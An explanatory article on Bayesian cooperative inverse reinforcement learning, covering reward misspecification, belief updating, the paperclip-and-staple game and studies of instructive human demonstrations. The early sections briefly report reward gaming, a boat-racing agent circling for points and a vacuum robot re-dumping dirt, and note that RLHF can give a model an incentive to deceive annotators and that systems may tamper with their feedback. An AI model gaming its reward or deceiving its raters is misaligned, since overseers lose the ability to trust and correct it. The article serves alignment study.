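# Bayesian Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Aligning an Agent That Is Uncertain What Its User Wants

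## The problem, the game and the belief update

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of an artificial agent that works for a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. Its two players are a human and a "robot", which can be any artificial agent, with or without a body. Both earn reward according to the human's reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing that can happen, but only the human knows that function. The robot has to infer it from what the human does, and usually has to start helping before the inference is complete. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed the model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, the problem of getting a machine's objectives to match those of the people it serves. Later authors often call such a game an assistance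 game. In the Bayesian treatment, the robot keeps a probability distribution over the reward functions the human might have, revises it after each human action, and picks the actions that earn the most reward on average under that distribution.

### Why a hand-written reward goes wrong

Designers of autonomous systems usually write down a reward function and let an optimisation algorithm find behaviour that scores well, rather than programming the behaviour step by step. This works if the function captures everything the designer cares about, but often the function leaves something out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example from Russell and Norvig: if a designer rewards a vacuum robot for each act of cleaning up dirt, the optimal policy is to clean up some dirt, dump it out and clean it up again. Hadfield-Menell's (2021) doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem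 in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a system that researchers trained to play a boat-racing video game, using the in-game score as its reward. The system went round in circles, in the wrong direction, collecting an item that raised the score at the expense of winning the race.

In both cases the optimiser worked correctly, so a better one would not have helped. Hadfield-Menell argues that it would make matters worse, because more capable systems exploit the gap between the stated and the intended objective more effectively, and because people deploy them where more is at stake. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who relies on a machine they cannot effectively interfere with should make sure its purpose is the one they really want. For some tasks, even a rough statement of the purpose is hard to write. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*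 (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where a driver balances several aims at once and it is hard to say exactly how much weight each should get.

This difficulty resembles what economists call the principal–agent problem, in which an employer sets incentives and an employee with their own desires responds in ways the employer did not intend. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the machine case is different. They attribute the misalignment there entirely to missing information, since anyone who could characterise the correct reward function could program it in. This argument assumes that a robot with the right reward function would pursue it. CIRL makes the same assumption and does not model systems for which it is false.

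Developers of AI assistants commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead of hand-written rewards. They train a model to produce responses that human annotators prefer, but the annotators' ratings are still a proxy for what the user wants. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues point out in *AssistanceZero* (2025) that annotators sometimes approve of unhelpful responses, which gives the model an incentive to deceive them. They also point out that training a model to get high ratings for single responses discourages it from asking what the user meant.

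Another suggestion is to infer the reward function from behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The robot watches the human, works out the human's reward function and then acts on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of coffee to show why this is not enough. People's behaviour in the morning is good evidence that they want coffee, but a robot that adopted the inferred reward function as its own would want coffee for itself, which would not help them. The remedy is to give the robot one permanent objective, to maximise reward *for the human*, and let learning improve only its knowledge of that reward.

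They also point to a difficulty that is harder to remove, which is that IRL assumes the human does the task efficiently while the robot only watches. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches very little about making coffee. A person who wanted the robot to take over the job would show it where the spare supplies are and explain what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try to make a cup itself and get it wrong. These are sensible ways to teach and learn, but they don't fit IRL's assumptions.

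### Planning, and planning in reverse

The formal definitions start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a single agent acting over time. An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition distribution $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from that state onwards if it acts optimally. The action-value $Q(s,a)$ is the total it can expect if it takes action $a$ now and acts optimally afterwards:

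$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a).$$

An agent in an MDP sees the state it is in. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), some of the state is hidden, and the agent receives only observations that depend on it. A single observation is generally not enough to act well on, so the agent needs its whole history. It can compress that history into a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states, and a classic result is that it loses nothing by choosing actions from the belief alone. Efficient algorithms exist for MDPs, but solving POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems.

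IRL reverses planning by inferring a reward function from behaviour. In 1998 Stuart Russell defined the problem as finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. Two years later Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. IRL is difficult because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, and many more plausible functions also fit. Early algorithms used a heuristic to choose one, such as preferring the reward function under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

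In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to keep the whole set and attach probabilities to it. They drew a four-state example in which a high reward at any one of three states would explain what the expert does, and concluded that only a probability distribution can represent what the observer knows. Their method needs a prior $P(R)$, the distribution over reward functions before any observation, and a likelihood $P(O \mid R)$, the probability of the observed behaviour $O$ if the reward function were $R$. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior, the distribution after the observation:

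$$P(R \mid O) \propto P(O \mid R)\,P(R).$$

The prior encodes knowledge of the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer who has no such knowledge, a prior concentrated near zero when most states probably do not matter, and a prior with peaks at both ends for planning problems, where a few goal states are worth a lot and the rest little. They also proved that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, the Ng–Russell algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, so the older method also used a prior, though implicitly. The likelihood assumes that the expert is trying to maximise reward and is not, say, exploring, and that the expert's policy does not change with what has happened before. Someone who teaches a robot and adjusts to what it has already learned violates the second assumption.

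*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still defines the goal of Bayesian IRL as computing a posterior over reward functions from a prior and a model that links the expert's policy to the reward.

### From a hidden goal to a shared game

IRL, Bayesian or not, ends with an estimate and does not cover what an assistant should do while it is still unsure. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues addressed that question in 2007, nine years before CIRL, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. They modelled the assistant's problem as a POMDP in which the hidden part of the state is the user's goal. Fern and Tadepalli introduced the name hidden-goal MDP in 2010 in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, and Fern, Natarajan and colleagues developed the model at length in a 2014 journal article with the same title as the 2007 paper. At the start of an episode,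 the user picks a goal from a finite set, for instance a dish to cook or a folder to open. The assistant sees the world and the user's actions but not the goal, and tries to maximise the user's total reward.

The hidden-goal model already has CIRL's unchanging hidden objective, shared reward and evidence from actions. But it takes the user's policy as given, as a fixed function from states and goals to actions that "need not be optimal in any sense", which makes the user part of the assistant's environment. In CIRL the human is a second decision-maker, whose policy is part of the solution to the game. The model needs this to represent a human who gives up a little reward now to inform the robot. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) explain in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* that CIRL is called "cooperative" because the robot faces an IRL problem and the human has an incentive to make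 it easier.

In practice the two approaches are closer than their definitions suggest. A robot needs to predict what people will do, and this is commonly done by fixing a model of the human and computing the robot's best response, the policy that gets the most reward given that fixed behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues, who credit both Fern's group and Hadfield-Menell's with introducing assistance games, begin this way.

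### The game and one round of it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game as a tuple, that is, an ordered list of ingredients:

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle.$$

In an invented example, a human and a robot are moving books from the floor of a study to shelves. The human may want the books arranged by colour, or may only want them off the floor.

- $S$ is the set of world states. Here a state records where every book is.
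- $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the human and to the robot. They need not be the same, since the robot may reach higher or carry more.
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ is the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
- $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters $\theta$. A value of $\theta$ fixes which reward function the human has, so in the example $\Theta$ has two members, "by colour" and "off the floor".
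- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward that both players receive.
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ is a joint distribution over the starting state and the reward parameter. It contains the robot's prior over $\theta$.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, as in an MDP.

Laidlaw and colleagues allow the parameter $\theta$ to be any information that encodes the shared goal, not just a label or a list of weights. They suggest that in a programming task it could be the set of tests that the finished code should pass.

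The game begins with a draw from $P_0$, which determines where the books are and what the human wants. Only the human observes $\theta$. At each step, both players observe the current state and choose their actions at the same time. For example, the human might put a red book beside another red book while the robot picks up an atlas. Both receive the same reward and see what the other did, and the world moves to its next state according to $T$. Because the choices are simultaneous, the robot can't use the human's latest action until the next step. In many later versions, the players take turns.

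In this definition, $\theta$ never changes during the game. Each human action is therefore evidence about the same unknown, and old evidence counts as much as recent evidence. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops this condition and allows a new $\theta$ in every round, so that an assistant can cope with changing preferences.

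Another assumption is that both players know the prior. Since the human also sees every state and action, a human who knows how the robot reasons can work out what it currently believes and choose actions with that belief in mind. This is optimistic about real users, since few people could state the prior used by a device they own.

Both players receive the reward, but the robot cannot observe it during play. The formal definition makes the robot's policy a function of past states and actions only, so everything the robot learns about $\theta$ during play comes from interpreting the human's behaviour. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues differ here too, since their assistant observes the reward after each round. It can therefore learn by trial and error, which is a different learning problem from the one in the 2016 paper.

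CIRL also places the human inside the game, so the model can represent the system's influence on the person giving feedback. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) observes that most earlier methods treat the people who give feedback as outside the environment, and that manipulation and reward tampering arise exactly when the feedback mechanism is in fact inside the environment, where the system can influence it.

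### How the robot updates its belief

Write $b_t(\theta)$ for the probability that the robot assigns to $\theta$ at step $t$. It starts from the prior. When the robot sees the human take action $a^H_t$ in state $s_t$, it multiplies the probability of each $\theta$ by the likelihood of that action under $\theta$, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) = \frac{\pi^H(a^H_t \mid s_t, \theta)\; b_t(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi^H(a^H_t \mid s_t, \theta')\; b_t(\theta')}.$$

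Nothing else affects the belief update. The robot's own action gives it no information about $\theta$, because it chose that action without knowing $\theta$. The next state adds no information once the robot has seen both actions, because the transition distribution does not depend on $\theta$.

The function $\pi^H(a \mid s, \theta)$ is the human model. If it said that people always take the best action, a single slip would rule out the truth for good. The usual choice is softer. Ramachandran and Amir made the probability of an action grow exponentially with its value, and most Bayesian IRL has followed them:

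$$\pi^H(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a;\theta))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a';\theta))}.$$

The rationality coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the human favours better actions. At $\beta = 0$ the human picks at random, and as $\beta$ approaches infinity the probability of picking the best action approaches 1. Between these extremes, slightly worse actions are somewhat less likely than the best one, and terrible actions are much less likely. The choice probabilities depend on the product of $\beta$ and $Q$, so a value of $\beta$ can be interpreted only if the scale of the rewards is known.

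In the study, the prior is 0.5 for each goal and $\beta = 2$. The human holds a red book, and there are two free gaps equally close by, one next to the red books and one among the green. If the goal is "by colour", the gap by the red books is worth 1 and the other 0. If the goal is "off the floor", the two gaps are worth the same. The human puts the book with the red ones. Under "by colour" the likelihood of that action is $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 0.88. Under "off the floor" it is 0.5, since the human has no reason to prefer either gap. The posterior probability of "by colour" is

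$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.64.$$

The human then makes the same choice with a second red book. The robot applies the same two likelihoods to its belief of 0.64, which rises to about 0.76. Each such action multiplies the odds in favour of "by colour" by about 1.76, so after five of them the belief would be about 0.94.

The robot's belief in "by colour" changes slowly because an indifferent human would also look tidy half the time. Even if the robot assumed the human was perfectly rational ($\beta$ infinite), its belief would reach only two thirds after the first book. If the human instead put a book among the green ones, a robot using $\beta = 2$ would lower its belief from 0.5 to about 0.19, and later evidence could raise it again. With $\beta$ infinite, the belief would fall to zero and stay there whatever the human did next.

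Researchers still use the exponential model. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) keeps it while allowing different demonstrators to have different rewards. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) instead gives the robot several policies for each goal and averages over them to get the likelihood of an action. This allows for people reaching the same goal in different ways. The same Bayes filter updates the belief with either model.

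Ramachandran and Amir defended the exponential form of the human model on grounds of convenience, arguing that it fits their assumptions and is easy to reason with. Watching the human for longer can't settle whether the model is right. Hadfield-Menell notes that with unlimited data a robot can learn how its environment works, but cannot learn the goal without an assumption about how goals lead to behaviour. For example, a person who wants books arranged by colour and usually chooses well can fill a shelf in exactly the same way as a person who wants them mixed up and usually chooses badly, and the robot can tell the two apart only by relying on its human model.

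The robot also has to solve a separate planning problem for each candidate $\theta$ to compute $Q(s,a;\theta)$. This is trivial with two goals but often too slow to do directly when $\Theta$ is large or continuous. Ramachandran and Amir therefore sampled from the posterior by moving between neighbouring reward functions, so that the optimal policy for one was a good starting point for finding the next.

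### What the robot maximises

The robot's objective is the expected total reward,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right],$$

where the expectation covers the chance events in the world, the human's actions and the robot's uncertainty about $\theta$. The robot does not have to settle on a value of $\theta$ before it acts.

Suppose the robot can either shelve one book by colour or, in the same time, push three books into the nearest gaps. Shelving one by colour is worth 1 whichever goal the human has, because the book is off the floor and in its proper place. Filling the gaps is worth 3 if the human only wants a clear floor, and 0 if the human wants the books ordered by colour.

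| Human actions seen | Belief in "by colour" | Expected reward, one book by colour | Expected reward, three books in the nearest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1 | 1.50 |
| One | 0.64 | 1 | 1.09 |
| Two | 0.76 | 1 | 0.73 |

After one observation, "by colour" is the more probable goal, and a robot that acted on its best guess would start sorting. A robot that averages over its belief still fills the gaps, because it stands to gain more if the less probable goal is true. After the second observation, it switches to sorting.

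The robot may do better still by waiting. Suppose it has seen one action and can watch another before committing. With probability about 0.74, the human will again put a red book with the red ones, after which sorting is best and earns 1. Otherwise the belief in "by colour" drops to about 0.30, and filling the gaps is worth about 2.11. The average is 1.29, against 1.09 for acting at once, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay reduces the reward by less than 0.2. The robot needs no separate incentive to gather information, because the value of information follows from the expected reward as long as the robot plans more than one step ahead.

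The expectation also depends on how the human behaves. One can fix the human's policy and find the robot's best response, or find the best pair of policies for the two players. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair reduces to solving a POMDP for a single planner, and that some optimal pair depends on the past only through the current state and the robot's belief. They also acknowledged that such a pair assumes perfect coordination before the human learns $\theta$, and that nobody can program a person to follow the human's policy in the pair.

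The word "Bayesian" adds less to CIRL than it might suggest, because the 2016 definition already has a prior, inside $P_0$, and the belief already carries everything the robot needs to remember. The tuple has no human model, and so no $\beta$ or likelihood, because the players have yet to choose the human's policy. Calling an application of CIRL Bayesian means that its designer has supplied a likelihood and that the robot uses the full posterior in its decisions rather than only a best guess. In the 2016 paper's navigation experiment, by contrast, the robot computes one estimate of $\theta$ from a demonstration and then acts as if that estimate were true.

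## Paperclips and staples: learning from a demonstration

The simplest game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse has one move for each player. A human and a robot make office supplies. The human goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot sees what the human made and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. If the human and robot together make $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples, each receives $\theta p + (1-\theta) q$. The robot starts with a uniform prior over $\theta$. Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, used the same game to illustrate CIRL in slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) put online.

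The game is a small example of apprenticeship learning, in which a person demonstrates a task and a machine then does it alone. The paper divides such games into a learning phase, in which the human acts and the robot may act too, and a deployment phase, in which only the robot acts. The robot gets no further information about $\theta$ once deployment begins, so its half of the problem is easy to solve.

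### Acting on the mean

When the robot's turn comes, making 50 of each is worth 50 whatever $\theta$ is. Making 90 staples is worth $90(1-\theta)$ and making 90 paperclips is worth $90\theta$, so their expected values depend only on the mean of $\theta$ under the robot's belief. The robot should make 90 staples if the mean is below 4/9, 90 paperclips if it is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between. Without a demonstration the mean is 1/2, so the robot should make 50 of each.

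In the paper's example, a human makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 1/3, one of each item if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips if it is higher. If a robot knows this rule and sees the human make two staples, its posterior is uniform on $[0, \tfrac{1}{3})$, with a mean of 1/6. The robot should then act as though $\theta$ were 1/6, which gives staples an expected value of 75, the mixed batch 50 and paperclips 15.

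The same shortcut works when deployment lasts many steps. Ramachandran and Amir proved it for Bayesian IRL, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues carried the result over to the deployment phase. The proof starts from a fixed policy $\pi$. How often $\pi$ visits each state depends on the policy and on the transition distribution, but not on the rewards. If $R$ is the list of rewards for all the states, and $w(s,\pi)$ is the list of expected discounted visits to them when starting from $s$, the value of the policy is

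$$V^\pi(s, R) = w(s,\pi) \cdot R.$$

This is linear in $R$, so averaging over the robot's belief gives

$$\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s,R)] = w(s,\pi)\cdot \mathbb{E}[R].$$

The policy with the highest expected value is therefore the optimal policy for the mean reward function, so the robot can average the candidate reward functions and then solve a single ordinary MDP.

Averaging the reward functions is the same as averaging $\theta$ only if the reward is linear in $\theta$, as it is for paperclips and staples. Suppose instead that $\theta$ is the number of the shelf where someone wants a book, and that the robot earns 1 for the right shelf and 0 for any other. If the robot thinks shelves 1 and 3 are equally likely and rules out the rest, the mean of $\theta$ is 2, but shelf 2 is certainly wrong. The mean reward function gives 0.5 each to shelves 1 and 3 and 0 to shelf 2, so a robot that maximizes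 it will pick shelf 1 or shelf 3.

The mean is also the right summary only because the players are scored by the reward they obtain. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish this game from one in which the robot only has to identify the reward function, and both players are scored on the accuracy of its answer. In the second game, the robot reports the most probable reward function, which may be a poor guide to action if several others are nearly as probable.

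The shortcut fails if the robot will learn more about $\theta$ before it finishes acting. The proof assumes that the robot acts the same way whatever $\theta$ is. If the robot responds to later human actions, which depend on $\theta$, then its own actions also depend on $\theta$, and it can no longer average the rewards separately from its choices.

The office game shows how much value is lost by planning with $\theta$ fixed at its mean. Before the demonstration the mean is 1/2. If $\theta$ really were 1/2, each of the human's three moves would be worth 1 and the robot's best batch would be 50 of each item, so a robot that planned the whole game this way would assign no value to watching the human first. But if the human makes two of whichever item they prefer, two staples lower the mean to 1/4 and two paperclips raise it to 3/4. The robot then makes 90 of the preferred item, with an expected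 value of 67.5. Watching is therefore worth 17.5 to both players, which a plan based on the prior mean ignores. Games with several rounds need POMDP methods, which account for how the robot's beliefs may change.

### Why the human should sometimes make one of each

In an expert demonstration, the human earns as much as possible on their own move and ignores what the robot will learn. Two staples are worth $2(1-\theta)$, one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth $2\theta$. The expert makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 1/2 and two paperclips if it is above. At 1/2, all three moves are equally good, and the paper's expert makes one of each.

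A robot that expects an expert responds to two staples with 90 staples and to two paperclips with 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that $\theta$ is exactly 1/2 and makes 50 of each, even though that exact value has probability zero under a uniform prior. The robot also makes 50 of each if it expects an imperfect human. Under the exponential human model with any positive $\beta$, the human is most likely to make one of each when $\theta = 1/2$, and this probability falls at the same rate on both sides, so the posterior mean is still 1/2.

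Now let the human take the robot's response into account. Each opening move leads to a known total:

| Human makes | Robot makes | Total reward | If θ = 0.30 | If θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 64.40 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 27.60 | 45.08 |

Making two staples is the better opening only if $92(1-\theta)$ exceeds 51, so $\theta$ must be below 41/92, or about 0.446. Making two paperclips is better only if $\theta$ is above 51/92, or about 0.554. Between those values, the human should make one of each. Someone with $\theta = 0.49$ slightly prefers staples and gives up 0.02 by making one of each instead of two staples (1 against 1.02). But the robot's batch is then worth 50 instead of 45.9, so the total rises by 4.08.

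This proves the theorem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were after. Write $\pi^E$ for the expert's policy and $\mathbf{br}(\cdot)$ for the best response to a policy. There are apprenticeship games in which

$$\mathbf{br}(\mathbf{br}(\pi^E)) \neq \pi^E.$$

If the robot responds as well as it can to a human who behaves like an expert, the human can do better by behaving differently. Ordinary IRL assumes expert behaviour, so a human who understands an IRL system and cares about what it will do later can have a reason to violate this central assumption.

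The theorem shows only that such games exist, and in this one the gain is small. The human departs from expert behaviour for about 11% of the possible values of $\theta$, and gains at most about 5 by doing so. Averaged over the uniform prior, the total reward rises from 69.00 to 69.27. Even if the human could tell the robot the value of $\theta$ directly, the average would be only 69.28.

The robot ends up with a false belief in these cases. When the human with $\theta = 0.49$ makes one of each, a robot that expects an expert becomes certain that $\theta$ is 0.5, but it still makes the right batch. If it learned the human's real rule, its posterior would be uniform between 41/92 and 51/92. The mean would still be 0.5 and the robot would choose the same batch, so neither player would gain by changing policy. Hadfield-Menell calls such a pair of mutual best responses a pedagogic equilibrium.

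A person who acts well alone is not always easy to help, and this also holds when people do not yet know what they want. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a human who learns the value of several options by trying them, helped by a robot that sees the choices but not the rewards. They found that, with the robot's help, a human whose choices show the robot what rewards they have received can do better than one who performs better alone.

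### When the players use different codes

The human and the robot can each respond as well as possible to the other and still miss the best outcome. Suppose the robot takes two paperclips as a request for staples and two staples as a request for paperclips. A human with $\theta = 0.1$, who strongly prefers staples, should then make two paperclips. The robot responds with 90 staples, for a total of 81.2, whereas two staples would lead to 90 paperclips and a total of 10.8. If every human follows this reversed code, the robot is right to read their actions that way, but the natural code would have given this human a total of 82.8.

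The difference between 81.2 and 82.8 is small, but the total is only 10.8 if this human uses the natural code and the robot uses the reversed one. Hadfield-Menell proves in his thesis, with a different game, that a pedagogic equilibrium can earn less than the best pair of policies. He also points out that a game can have several optimal pairs in which the robot interprets the same behaviour in opposite ways. The robot therefore cannot determine which code a particular person is using just by running an algorithm that finds one optimal pair.

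The 2016 paper left open how two independent players arrive at policies that are best responses to each other. In the office game, expert behaviour is an obvious starting point, and the human needs to make only one adjustment from there to reach the good equilibrium. Other games may have no such starting point. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study players who interact repeatedly and can adjust to each other, and give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for that setting. They measure performance by "assistance regret", the difference between what the players earn over all rounds and what the best pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned.

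### Instructive demonstrations on a grid

In the office game, one can check every policy. For larger problems, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised a way to approximate the human's best response to a robot that uses IRL. Their method applies when the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a state such as its closeness to a landmark. The parameter $\theta$ is the list of weights. Adding up the features along a path $\tau$ gives its feature counts $\phi(\tau)$, and the reward for the whole path is $\phi(\tau)^\top\theta$.

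Some IRL algorithms look for weights whose predicted feature counts match the counts in the demonstration. A human who knows the true $\theta$ can work out the counts that the robot would predict for it, written $\phi_\theta$, and choose a path that comes close to them. The paper's rule balances this against the reward earned on the way:

$$\tau^H \leftarrow \arg\max_\tau \; \phi(\tau)^\top \theta \;-\; \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\rVert^2.$$

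The number $\eta$ sets how much weight the human puts on teaching. The rule produces an expert demonstration at $\eta = 0$ and what the paper calls an instructive demonstration at higher values.

The two can look quite different, because $\phi_\theta$ is an average over all the paths a noisy human might take, and the human can show only one. Suppose a map has two good places, worth 1.0 and 0.9 per step, and the human has ten steps. An expert spends all ten at the better place and earns 10. The robot expects people with these preferences to divide their time, averaging 5.5 steps at the first place and 4.5 at the second. A path with five steps at the first, one step of travel and four steps at the second earns only 8.6, but its counts are much closer to that average. Its squared mismatch is 0.5, compared with 40.5 for the expert's path. The rule therefore selects this path over the expert's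 whenever $\eta$ is above 0.035.

The human cares about the robot's regret, which is the reward it loses by acting on its inferred $\theta$ instead of the true one. Calculating the regret for every possible path would take too long, so squared distance serves as a stand-in here.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule on a navigation task. In the first half of each game, a human steered the robot around a grid, starting from the middle, while its learning algorithm observed. The robot then started from a random place and had to navigate by itself. The reward depended on either 3 or 10 features, each measuring closeness to a fixed point that both players knew. The researchers drew 500 random sets of weights, each weight between −1 and 1, and used every set for both an expert and an instructive demonstration. The robot learned by maximum-entropy IRL, a feature-matching method in which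 a path's probability increases exponentially with its reward.

The humans in this experiment were simulated. A program produced both kinds of demonstration, and no person steered anything.

In the example that the paper illustrates, the expert goes straight to the place with the highest reward and stays there. The robot learns where that place is and little else. The instructive demonstration visits both areas of high reward, and the robot's inferred map looks much more like the true one. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives the averages, where lower is better on every measure:

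| Measure | Expert, 3 features | Instructive, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Instructive, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Difference in predicted paths (KL divergence) | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between inferred and true rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations cut regret, the main measure, by 98% with 3 features and by 73% with 10. The researchers analysed the three measures separately because they were only weakly correlated. The F statistic, which compares the difference between the two kinds of demonstration with the remaining variation, was above 962 for each measure, whereas chance alone would usually give a value near 1. The size of the reductions is more informative than the F values, because a simulation can supply enough cases to give even a small difference a large F value.

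With 10 features, regret fell sharply although the inferred rewards were hardly closer to the true ones (13.3 against 15.3). The robot can navigate well without getting every weight right, as long as its errors do not change where it goes. On the other two measures, instructive demonstrations had a larger advantage with 3 features than with 10. The researchers took this as a sign that a reward with fewer features is easier to teach.

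The design favours the instructive human in two ways. This human knew exactly how the robot would learn, including how much noise it expected, which few real users could know. And regret counts only what the robot loses after the demonstration, so the table leaves out the reward the human gave up to teach.

### How much noise the robot should expect

Maximum-entropy IRL has a setting that plays the role of the rationality coefficient $\beta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied it while the simulated human kept giving instructive demonstrations, and regret was lowest at intermediate values.

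At the low end, the robot thinks the human moves at random and expects the same behaviour for every $\theta$, so no demonstration can teach it anything. At the high end, it expects the single best path for each $\theta$, but many values of $\theta$ share the same best path, so the human can't show the robot which of them is the true one. In between, the robot expects somewhat different behaviour for each $\theta$, and the human can use those differences to teach it.

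The office game shows the same effect. A perfect expert makes two staples whether $\theta$ is 0.1 or 0.4, so a robot that assumes perfection cannot tell these values apart. With $\beta = 2$, the robot gives that action a probability of about 0.80 if $\theta$ is 0.1 and about 0.47 if it is 0.4. Two staples are then evidence for the lower value, because an expert with $\theta = 0.4$ has a weaker preference for staples and is more likely to make something else.

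That experiment changed only what the robot assumed. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied what happens when the human's behaviour changes and the robot models it correctly. They proved that noisy behaviour can reveal everything about the reward in cases where perfect behaviour reveals nothing. For example, suppose the first of two actions is always better, by a margin that depends on $\theta$. A perfect human takes the first action every time. With $\beta = 1$, a noisy human takes it 62% of the time if the margin is 0.5 and 88% of the time if the margin is 2. After enough choices, the robot can recover the margin from how often the human takes the first action.

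Chan and colleagues found similar effects for other departures from rationality. In one simulation, a driver had to merge into traffic, and the robot tried to infer which of four reward functions the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead drove much the same way under all four, so the robot learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes went off the road to overtake, but only if they cared enough about speed. Their worse driving removed about half of the robot's initial uncertainty, measured as entropy.

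These gains require the right model of the human. When Chan and colleagues had the robot treat a systematically biased human as noisy, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. An intermediate $\beta$ allows for random mistakes but does not correct for someone who makes the same mistake every time.

### Demonstrations by real people

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted that experienced users would give demonstrations suited to fast learning instead of maximum reward. They warned designers to prepare for this, since wrong assumptions about users have exposed software faults before. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) questions how well people could do this, because teaching a robot optimally requires thinking about how the robot learns as well as about the task. Near-optimal demonstrations may be easier to give.

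*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026), a study first presented in 2016, found that people do change their behaviour when they teach. In one experiment, 60 people recruited online moved around a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or lost them two points, which makes eight possible reward functions. Half the participants only had to do the task. The other half knew that an observer would watch their path and then use what it revealed on a different grid, and that the observer's points would be added to their own bonus. This resembles the office game, in which a demonstration is followed by a deployment that rewards both players.

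Participants who only did the task took efficient routes. Those who were teaching visited a wider variety of safe colours and often went back and forth over them. On average, the teachers returned to a previously visited tile 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the other group. Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task. The algorithm recovered the true rewards more accurately from the teachers' paths.

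The experiment supports the prediction that people teach, and that an algorithm built for expert demonstrations can benefit from their teaching. It does not test the sacrifice at the centre of the theorem. Extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty, and the two groups earned about the same number of points. Unlike the human with $\theta = 0.49$, no participant had to decide whether to accept a loss now to make their partner better informed.

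Milli and Dragan used the same data to compare a robot that assumes people are only doing the task with one that assumes they are teaching. In theory, the second robot should be more accurate with people who teach. With the real participants who were trying to teach, it was slightly less accurate, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason may be that people vary, since the model of a teacher fit only 70% of these participants better than the model of someone just doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture of people, the second robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the first robot's hardly changed. The second robot was still more accurate in the simulation, so the mixture explains only part of the gap between theory and experiment. Real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify.

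## Preparing a meal together: planning over beliefs

In the office game, the robot finished learning before it acted. When a human and a robot work side by side, the robot has to act while it is still learning, and planning for the average reward function no longer works. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) studied such a game, in which the two players cook a meal.

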